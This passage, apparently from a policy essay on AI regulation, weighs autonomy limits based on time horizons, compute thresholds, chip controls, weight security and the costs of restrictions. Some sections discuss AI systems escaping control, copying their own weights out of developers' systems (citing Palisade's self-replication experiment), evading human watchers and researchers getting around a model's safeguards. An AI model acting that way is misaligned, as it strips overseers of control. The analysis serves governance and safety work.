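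The individual estimates have wide margins of error. A January note by one of the researchers who devised the measure (METR 2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Both intervals include eight hours, so Anthropic could have argued that Opus 4.6 was legal, and a regulator could have argued that Opus 4.5 was not.

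More data would narrow these intervals but not settle the dispute. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that METR's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis. But if the human timings were systematically wrong, the time horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which at the current pace would shift the crossing by more than four months. A regulator could therefore use the measure to forecast roughly when to act, but it is too imprecise for deciding whether a particular model is legal.

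Eight hours is at least a better limit than a few minutes. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A limit between 2 and 30 minutes would have separated models with almost the same ability.

### What the measure leaves out

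Despite its name, a time horizon measures how difficult a task an AI system can complete, not how long the system can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with an eight-hour time horizon might need only a few hours for a task that takes a person eight. Cohen's argument is about how far ahead a system plans for its own purposes, which a time horizon also doesn't measure. A system could be very good at week-long programming tasks and have no goals beyond the current one.

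The result also depends heavily on the kind of work. In its January note, METR reported time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer visually than for software tasks. METR's tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, whereas most long human projects involve other people and much background knowledge. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

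Data from inside AI companies gives lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, about 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. On that work, the agents had probably not passed an eight-hour limit. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal data with an extrapolation based on METR's chart. The extrapolation implied that in September 2026 agents could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent success, while the internal data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. The extrapolation relied on a separate capability index and wasn't a METR measurement, so the size of the gap is less certain than the comparison suggests. But other evidence also suggests lower capability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*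 (2026), Kelly Hong of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on the group's own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

The longer figures may be more relevant to loss of control. A system trying to escape would rely largely on programming and computer security, which METR's tasks cover, and it wouldn't have to write a good report. But it would need to be reliable at every stage, because one failure could alert the people watching.

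### Objections to drawing the line

Even a perfect measure of a model would not capture what people build around it. Outside software can run a model in a loop where it chooses a step, sees the result, stores notes and chooses again. The same model can therefore be at any of the levels that Mitchell and colleagues describe. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) similarly argues that limits on training compute don't cover the planning a system does while running, and proposes regulating how autonomously agents operate instead. Even a Scientist AI could drive an agent if somebody repeatedly asked it which action would best achieve a goal.

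Regulators could cover the whole system as people use it. This works when a company runs the model on its own servers and can see the software loop that keeps it working on a task, but not for open models, where anyone can add that software at home. Cohen's exemption for imitators has a similar weakness because, as he concedes, someone might retrain an imitator toward another objective and get superhuman performance.

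Agency is also a matter of degree. A continuous scale can still have a limit, as speed limits show, but there must be a reason to draw the line at one point and not slightly further on. Evans and colleagues raised the same difficulty about animal intelligence. Cohen's argument gives no reason to choose eight hours in particular. Aguirre would deal with this by keeping hard prohibitions for the extreme case of superintelligence and leaving unclear cases to liability, where a court can weigh the details.

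A more serious problem is that agency seems to grow with general ability. AI systems appear to have become capable of longer tasks mainly by becoming more reliable, recovering better from mistakes, and getting better at reasoning and using tools. Customers want these improvements for short tasks as well. If the improvements can't be separated from agency, a limit on agency would also limit general capability and make AI systems less useful for short tasks.

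Developers can, however, choose whether to reward a model for completing week-long projects or only for answering questions. Bengio's research is based on the hypothesis that a system can understand the world very well without acquiring goals. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can match the best agents at the work people want done. Until someone does, a rule based on this distinction would require companies to replace a known product with an unproven one.

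Finally, a developer could obey a limit on long tasks and still complete a long project by chaining short tasks. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, points out that large human projects are also easier to divide than they seem. Debugging one program is hard to divide, but a team can split a month-long software project into parts, and people split nearly every project that takes several years. If agents could do 80-hour tasks consistently, manager agents might divide a project of any size among worker agents.

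Cotra doubts that this would fully work. Workers benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project so that nobody needs to might take two months. In that case, a limit would still restrict the manager. But she thinks chaining might work surprisingly well for many software projects, since agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do, although it isn't clear how far this will go. A rule would therefore have to apply to the combined work of cooperating agents, much as the pharmacy logbook is used to total a customer's purchases over a month. That is feasible inside one company but much harder when the agents run on different services under different names.

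### Limits on training, permissions and running time

These objections apply to some kinds of restriction more than others. A regulator can limit how developers train systems, which tools and accounts the systems may use, or how long they may run before a person checks them.

| Limit | What the regulator checks | How someone could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Computing power and training method | Add agency later with outside software |
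| Permissions and tools | Access to accounts, machines and payments | Run an open model without the restrictions |
| Running time | Time since a person last approved the work | Carry notes over, or act within the interval |

Of these, only a limit on training works if a finished agent would be too dangerous even to test. It also has the widest effect, since it prevents a system's harmless uses along with the dangerous ones. Cohen's argument supports it for agents that could defeat human control, but gives much less reason to apply it to a coding assistant.

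Limits on permissions can be narrower. A company can let an agent work on a program for a week while refusing it access to payments, or require approval before it contacts anyone outside. Such a rule doesn't depend on measuring agency, and a company can't get around it by chaining short tasks, because no agent in the chain has the forbidden access. As with Luuk's proposal to restrict control, the weakness is that a capable enough system might find access that nobody meant to give it.

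A limit on unsupervised running time is easy to state and, for a company's own servers, easy to verify. Suppose an agent must stop every eight hours until a person approves its work. If it works five times as fast as a person, each review covers a full working week. A company running 100 such agents day and night would need 300 reviews a day. At 20 minutes each, these would take 100 hours, and people who review all day may well start approving work without reading it.

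Eight hours between checks is also too long to prevent some of the harm. The whole chain of copies in Palisade Research's experiment took less than three hours. Checks every two hours would have interrupted the chain, but they would cost four times as much. Aguirre describes enforcing such limits with chips that permit only a certain amount of computation before they need a new licence. Withholding the licence would switch the model off, but only on chips with this feature.

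For agents already on sale, restricting permissions seems the best starting point, with time limits as a second check on work that could do serious damage. Neither offers much protection against a system that can reliably defeat its safeguards. Cohen and colleagues proposed stopping such systems before they are built.

### Existing law

None of the best-known AI laws limits how long a system may work alone or how far ahead it may plan. They restrict autonomy indirectly, by regulating particular uses. Since 2018, European data-protection law has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. For high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the European AI Act requires human oversight suited to the system's level of autonomy, and the overseer must be able to stop the system. Self-driving cars have their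 own rules.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, including a model evading its developer's control, but it does not limit how autonomous a model can be. Under such laws, whether an agent can legally work unsupervised for a week depends on what it does in that time. A lawmaker who wanted to restrict autonomy itself would have to choose a measure and a limit almost from scratch.

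## Restricting chips and model weights

Computing power is easier to measure than autonomy, because inspectors can count chips and a developer can add up the calculations used to train a model. Restricting chips affects who can create a strong model, and securing the model's weights affects who else can use it.

A government that fails to control training has a much harder job later. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it. Once a dangerous model existed, officials would have to watch every small cluster that might hold a copy. Barnett adds that a developer who deleted such a model might be unable to prove to other countries that no copy remained, partly because ordinary training creates many copies.

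### Chips and fissile material

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. New ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so a rival supply chain is unlikely to appear suddenly.

The number of chips needed to train a large model is also large enough to notice. Suppose a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and training takes 10²⁶ operations. A developer with 100,000 such chips would finish in about a month, while someone with ten would need almost 800 years.

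Aguirre thinks chips are easier to manage than uranium in one respect, because manufacturers can build locks into them. These locks could make a chip work only in a known location, or prevent it from connecting to chips outside an approved list, which would limit the size of the system anyone could assemble. Many phones already use similar hardware to block unapproved software. But Barnett cautions that the monitoring tools for AI chips are still prototypes, and that an international agreement would need tools that could withstand tampering by a government.

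The analogy between chips and fissile material fails mainly because the computation needed to train a model with a given capability keeps falling. By contrast, the International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades counted 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. Inspectors can also distinguish reactor fuel from weapons-grade uranium by measuring it, but they can't tell by looking at a chip whether it trained a dangerous model or forecast the weather. Finally, a bomb consumes its plutonium, whereas developers can reuse chips after a training run, and people can copy the resulting model file.

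Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track than new ones. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have moved some there anyway, and smuggled chips may leave no formal records. For a ban on dangerous training, the number of untracked chips matters more than their share of the total, since even a small share might be enough for one large training run. Researchers are also getting better at spreading a training run over many sites, which could let someone combine small clusters that each looked harmless. Barnett would therefore encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips.

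### Compute thresholds in law

The usual legal measure is the total number of arithmetic operations in training, known as FLOP. Developers can estimate it before training by multiplying six by the number of weights and the number of words or word pieces in the training text. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion word pieces would need about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

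That would put it just above the European threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, which gives its developer extra duties to assess risks, report serious incidents and protect the model. The developer may contest the presumption, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission starts enforcing them a year later, according to the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

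California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher. According to PolicyRisk, the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). A "large" frontier developer must also have had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. A 2023 federal executive order used the same threshold for reporting, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

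These laws use the threshold to decide which developers have to do safety work. None of them bans a model for exceeding it, so a mistake is less serious than it would be under a ban. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) accepts that computing power is only a proxy for risk, but still prefers it to capability tests as the main threshold.

### How efficiency erodes a threshold

Better training methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations. To estimate how fast this happens, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used scores from 38 sets of test questions to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within a family differ in size but share a training method, so the differences in their scores reveal how much capability extra computing power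 buys. On average, the relationship was:

capability = 0.168 × ln(operations) + *b*

Here *b* stands for the quality of the training method, which rose by about 0.297 a year among leading models. To get the same improvement from computing power alone, a developer would have to multiply the number of operations by e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. So each year a given capability takes about one sixth as many operations as the year before. A capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

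Ho and colleagues call the estimate highly uncertain. The yearly reduction ranged from none to fiftyfold, depending on which Llama family they used. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. The table applies different rates to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until it falls below 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
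| 3× | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²² | 7 months |

A regulator can follow the trend by lowering the threshold, but each cut subjects more developers to the rules. The European Commission can revise the EU threshold without full approval from Parliament. In California, a state department can only recommend changes to the definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

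In December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Most of that year's models would therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and that regulators should also consider what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research (凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)).

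Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. A company is more credible when it asks for a rule that would cover more of its own models than when the rule would mainly burden its rivals. But with sixfold gains each year, the lower threshold would offset only about 15 months of progress.

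The disclosure also worries people who want international agreements. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking computing power. If leading models need so little computing power, clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to produce dangerous ones. A reply points out that because the disclosure says "most", Anthropic's strongest models may still have used more than 10²⁶. In that case, the old threshold would still cover the most capable models for now, but miss those just behind them.

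The total computing power used in training also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that letting a model work longer on each question can greatly change its risks without more training, and that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 percent of the computing power used for the original training. It quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Yet in the legal regimes that *Beyond Training* (2026) compares, no duty depends on how much computing power a model uses after training. *Beyond Training* still considers thresholds useful for choosing which models to examine more closely, which is roughly how European law uses them.

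Chips could remain a good control point even if thresholds for single training runs become obsolete, because developers also need chips for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If AI quadruples a laboratory's effective labour, progress becomes about 2.1 times as fast with the same computing power, and 4 times as fast if computing power also quadruples. Tadepalli estimates that AI itself accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration once growth in research computing is included, whereas METR had attributed 80 percent to AI. This estimate depends on the model, but it supports limiting a laboratory's total computing power for research as well as the size of its largest training run.

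### A treaty that restricts research too

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict research as well as chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Barnett, want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people can develop it safely.

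The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². Computing clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be allowed only in monitored facilities. Inspectors would check how these facilities used their chips. People could keep using existing AI systems. Several models that existed in 2025 had already exceeded the ban's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

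Other proposals are far more permissive. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares four that specify a limit, and their bans begin at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ operations. Aguirre's ban starts at 10²⁷, and he would also cap how fast a system can run. The thousandfold range equals almost four years of progress at sixfold yearly gains. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be disastrous.

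The treaty also restricts research because of these same gains in efficiency. If someone secretly trained a model on 16 permitted chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, reaching 10²⁴ operations would take about five years, which gives inspectors time to notice. But if efficiency improved sixfold each year, the same chips could produce an equally capable model in ten months after one year of gains, and in about 50 days after two. The coalition would have to monitor ever smaller clusters and eventually, Scher and colleagues fear, ordinary home computers.

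They assume a slower average gain of threefold a year but also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer design behind today's language models cut the computing power needed sevenfold by itself. A different approach to AI might need so little computing power that chip controls would hardly matter.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They would ban work that advances towards superintelligence or undermines the treaty's checks, with exceptions for specific applications such as self-driving cars. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned work, so governments could verify compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers.

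Research is a much worse control point than chips, and Barnett acknowledges that monitoring human researchers would achieve far less once AI systems could do the research themselves. But the argument for restricting research is sound if the goal is a lasting limit. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a ban on training above 10²⁴ operations would, after only 31 months, allow the capability that needs 10²⁶ today. Someone who thinks research restrictions are unworkable should therefore treat a compute cap as a way to gain a few years. Scher and colleagues say governments don't yet have the political will for either measure.

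### Who might take the weights

Once a model exists, its developer has to protect the file containing its weights. Barnett puts the weights of the largest open models at about 1 terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Criminals, competitors and foreign intelligence services might steal such a file, and the developer can try to keep all of them out.

Insiders are harder to guard against because they need access to do their work. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online. In January 2024 an employee of a customer of Mistral, a French company, leaked a version of a Mistral model. Both leaks came through people outside the company whom the developer had chosen to trust, so the risk isn't limited to a developer's own staff.

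A model could also copy its own weights out of the developer's systems. Palisade's self-copying experiment showed that some open models can install themselves on another machine when asked to. A model that writes code inside an AI company may have access similar to an employee's, but background checks and the threat of prison don't work on it, so the developer has to limit which systems it can reach. Limits on how much data can leave a secure system help in all of these cases, because weights are large and few people have a legitimate reason to move them.

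### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attacker each should withstand. The table includes the rough budget assumed for a single operation.

| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Up to $10,000 |
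| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by the most capable state services | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | Those services' highest-priority operations | Up to $1 billion |

Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that developers could not yet reach the highest level and would probably need help from national-security agencies to do so.

The security measures that Anthropic activated in May 2025 were meant to stop organised criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies and most employees. They were not meant to stop states that target the company specifically, or insiders with unusually sophisticated abilities or access. This is close to RAND's third security level, except that it doesn't cover the most dangerous insiders. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework uses RAND's levels directly, recommending the second for a model that could seriously help with biological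 weapons and the fourth for one that could fully automate AI research. Recommending these levels doesn't mean the company already meets them. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company meets a given level, because publishing the details of its defences would help attackers.

The remaining gap matters because the attackers with the largest budgets may also want a leading model most. Security also has to hold at every developer with a comparable model. Suppose five developers have models of similar strength and each has a 5 percent chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that at least one loses them within three years is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54 percent. If all five cut their yearly chance to 1 percent, the three-year chance would fall to about 14 percent. If only one did, it would be about 48 percent, so a common minimum standard does more than excellent security at a single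 company.

### How the law treats exfiltration

Stealing trade secrets is already a crime in the United States. In 2024, prosecutors charged a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. The threat of prosecution may deter an employee, but it is unlikely to deter a foreign intelligence service, and prosecution can't recover a file once it has been copied.

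California requires the safety frameworks that large developers publish to cover how they secure unreleased weights against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties", according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The Future of Privacy Forum puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of training a leading model.

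The duty to report thefts that lead to death or injury is narrower. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) says it covers only the weights "of a frontier model". A model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations doesn't count as a frontier model. Under that part of the law, the theft of many Claude models released in 2026 would not be reportable even if somebody died as a result, so the erosion of the compute threshold has also weakened the protection of weights.

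The European code of practice goes further by asking developers who sign it to send a first report within five days of a serious security breach, including exfiltration by a person or by the model itself. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* explains that developers must name the attackers they defend against, check the backgrounds of people with access to unreleased weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, and isolate models to reduce the risk that they copy themselves out.

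The United States also briefly had a rule on exporting model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to send the weights of the most powerful models to many countries, but exempting models whose weights anyone could download. The Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

### Open release

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. Publication is legal, including in California and the European Union. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. If only a limited group received the weights, authorities might still stop the weights from spreading, but they could hardly verify that nobody had made another copy.

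Open release therefore limits how long weight security can keep an ability from the public. If a company secures a model and another developer publishes an equally capable one eight months later, the security has delayed public access by at most eight months, however good it was. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the American leaders in about six months if the United States paused alone. A delay of that length could still give defenders time to repair software that the model could attack.

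### Distillation

*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. It doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so weight security doesn't prevent it. Distillation can also get around compute thresholds, because the new model may need much less training than the original did. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimate because such models depend on computing power that isn't counted in the models' own training totals.

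On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using their models' outputs to build competing ones. Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). AI companies do regularly distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but the complaint is that these six used other companies' models against the owners' terms.

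Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral, since American officials want support for tighter controls and Chinese developers want credit for their own research.

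If the American official is right, closing the route would widen the gap again, and the progress of Chinese models doesn't show that chip controls have failed. If the other account is right, Chinese companies would keep most of their progress without American outputs. Measuring how the gap changes after American companies restrict access would help show which account is right. A developer can check who its customers are and refuse suspicious ones, much as a DNA supplier does. But the supplier can also recognise many dangerous sequences, whereas a question that helps to train a rival model may look exactly like an ordinary one.

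### China's draft export controls

China has begun moving to protect its own models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that preventing misuse was one of its aims. Until a final list takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

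The draft restricts the transfer of models but leaves their use mostly free. Foreign customers could still send questions to Chinese models, so distillation of those models would also remain possible. The simplified licensing suggests that Beijing wants open releases to continue, but any licensing requirement lets officials refuse permission. If they began refusing it for the most capable models, the main source of freely available weights would shrink. That would make weight security elsewhere more effective, whether or not Beijing intended it.

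### Support for security and its limits

Weight security doesn't restrict what a company may build, so it appeals to people who oppose limits on capability. Companies want to protect an expensive asset from competitors. Officials who want their country to win a race in AI want to keep a leading model away from rivals, and people who fear a catastrophe want fewer groups to have dangerous models. The Trump administration's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) aimed to remove regulation that slows AI down, but it also called for work with developers to protect their technology from hackers and insiders. The same plan encouraged developers to release open weights, so people who support weight security don't necessarily oppose open release.

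Customers lose little from good security, since they can still use the model through the developer's servers. Most of the burden falls on the developer's researchers, who need more approvals and have less convenient access.

But security against theft doesn't stop people with lawful access from misusing a model. A company could use its own model to manipulate an election, a government could legally take control of a model and use it for surveillance, and a customer could ask a hosted model for help with a crime. Keeping everyone else out may even increase the power of whoever holds the model. Scher and colleagues warn that one to ten people might control a superintelligence built by a private company.

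Some security measures also restrain individual insiders. A rule that several people must approve any copying of the weights can stop a single executive as well as a thief, but not a company whose leaders agree or a government that orders them to hand the weights over.

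## What restrictions cost beneficial work

Securing a model's weights has little effect on its customers, but most other restrictions on AI burden people who intend no harm. To compare these burdens, a regulator needs to know how many of the people who take the restricted step are harmless, what the step is worth to them, whether they can get the same result another way, and who bears the loss.

Spillover is roughly the number of harmless users multiplied by what each one loses, which is how much worse their next-best option is than the restricted step. Suppose one rule makes a million people switch to something almost as good, at a loss of $5 each, while another leaves 1,000 researchers with no alternative, at a loss of $20,000 each. The second rule affects far fewer people but does four times as much damage, $20 million compared with $5 million. A loss may also matter more when it falls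 on researchers, because a large company can absorb a loss that would close a university laboratory.

When nearly all requests are harmless, most of the requests that even an accurate filter blocks will be harmless. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, reports that one existing safety system wrongly refuses around 0.5 percent of queries. Suppose a filter with this error rate also catches 95 percent of dangerous requests, and 1 request in 100,000 is dangerous. Out of a million requests, it would block nine or ten dangerous ones and about 5,000 harmless ones. Sending those 5,000 to a slightly weaker model would do much less damage than refusing them.

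### Comparing replication, weights and agency

The table applies these questions to three components of AI risk. Its entries are judgements, and only the use of agents has been measured to any extent.

| | Harmless share of users | What they lose | Alternative | Who bears most of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised self-copying | Very small | Very little | Get permission first | Safety researchers |
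| Free movement of weights | Small for secret models, large for open ones | Convenience, or a copy of their own | Use the developer's servers | Developers' staff and users of open models |
| Long tasks without supervision | Nearly all | Much of what they pay for | Shorter tasks with more checks | Customers and companies that sell agents |

A ban on unauthorised replication interferes with little beneficial work, because a general permission could cover backups and the other routine copying that companies do on machines they own or rent. Safety researchers need a separate exception, because RepliBench and the Palisade experiment could not have measured self-copying if the law had forbidden letting a model try it. Exempting sealed test systems would preserve most of this research.

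Weight security costs developers money and slows their research. A company with 1,000 researchers would lose the equivalent of 50 full-time staff if extra approvals took 5 percent of their time. A rich company could afford that, but a start-up might not. The conflict with open release is larger, because a law requiring strong security for every capable model would in effect ban publishing the weights. People who now run open models on their own machines could no longer keep their data private, adapt the model freely and study how it works inside. Safety researchers would also have fewer models to experiment on. In Palisade's experiment, for example, the models that copied their own weights were all open.

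Long-horizon agency clearly fails the condition that a restricted step should have few beneficial uses. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* reported that Codex, the company's agent for programming and other work, had more than 5 million weekly users. About 20 percent were knowledge workers rather than developers, and that group was growing more than three times as fast. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) found that the number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that each week more than 10 percent of users ran three or more agents at once.

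The study also found that the share of individual users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose almost tenfold between the start and middle of the year. An automated system estimated the task lengths, and submitting a task doesn't mean that the agent completed it. Still, the trend suggests that the eight-hour limit discussed earlier would have disrupted far fewer people if adopted in January than in July.

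The value of this use is harder to estimate. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as a year earlier. That figure covers all the company's products. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* quotes an analyst who calls Claude Code, the company's programming agent, the biggest driver of growth and says its annualized sales had passed $2.5 billion in February. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* also attributes the growth largely to Claude Code.

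Customers presumably value agents at more than they pay for them, so sales may understate the benefit. But sales don't show whether the benefit exceeds the expense of providing the agents, and *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company returned to an operating loss. Spending is also uneven. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), Anthropic had 11,900 customers who spent more than $100,000, while business users who didn't write code averaged less than $75 a month. A limit on agency would therefore probably affect software companies most, at least at first.

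None of these figures measures how much value a particular restriction would remove. A ban on capable agents would remove most of it, but requiring approval before an agent makes a payment would barely affect a programmer's work.

### Defenders and researchers

People who protect others from a danger often need the same abilities as people who want to cause it. Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, has filters that block penetration testing, in which specialists attack a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The filters also block most biology research, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. An older model answers the blocked requests instead. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers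 when an earlier version, Fable 5, came out with similar safeguards.

An Anthropic test gives an idea of what a defender loses. It measured how many of 1,829 publicly known software flaws the company's models could rediscover. Claude Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions, found 89.6 percent and missed about 190. The less capable Claude Opus 5.5, with its safeguards turned off, found 81.3 percent and missed about 340. Someone whose security request Fable blocks loses more than this comparison suggests, because the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, told Pogorelec that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the previous version's results in its searches for bugs.

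This is a good argument for giving defenders early access, but a weak one for giving everyone access. Anthropic lets business customers scan their code with Mythos 5.2 through a separate security product, even if they haven't qualified for wider access. The product gives them a list of flaws to repair, but not a general hacking tool. Defence is harder to separate from attack in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that people who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The tuberculosis projects suspended under the rules on dangerous pathogens had the same difficulty.

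### Power and displacement

Every exemption determines who keeps the restricted ability. If only a few companies may build or use the strongest models, other businesses, scientists and perhaps governments will depend on those companies. A rule that restricts sales but not internal use can make this worse, because the companies' staff keep working with models that the public can't see or test. AI companies already use their own products heavily. Johnston and colleagues found that the median researcher at OpenAI generated more than 50 times as much text with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025.

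Supporters of restrictions can reply that computing power would concentrate control over AI anyway, since a small group that downloaded a strong model still couldn't run it on the same scale as a company with 100,000 chips. This is true, but it doesn't justify adding legal privileges to an existing advantage. It would be better to design rules that grant fewer privileges. Regulators can apply safeguards to a developer's internal use, publish the criteria for exemptions and let an outside body hear appeals. They can also restrict steps where nobody needs a privileged position. DNA screening, for example, puts every customer through the same kind of check, whichever AI model they used. Nobody has measured how much power these different rules would concentrate, so the comparison rests on judgement.

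Restrictions can also push work to places with looser rules. In June 2026 many customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Digit reports that Anthropic, with government approval, first restored Mythos to a group of American organisations while other domestic and international partners waited. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the claim, said that other models, including GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software vulnerabilities. If this is true, the restriction denied harmless customers a useful tool while attackers could still use several others.

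Displacement weakens a restriction more when the alternatives are better, as it did with the substitute method in the three-step project. If a rival's model is 90 percent as useful to an attacker, restricting the first model removes only a tenth of the risk. If no other model is nearly as useful, the restriction may remove most of the risk until a competitor catches up. Displacement is therefore a stronger objection to restricting a model that has many equals than to restricting the leading model for a few months.

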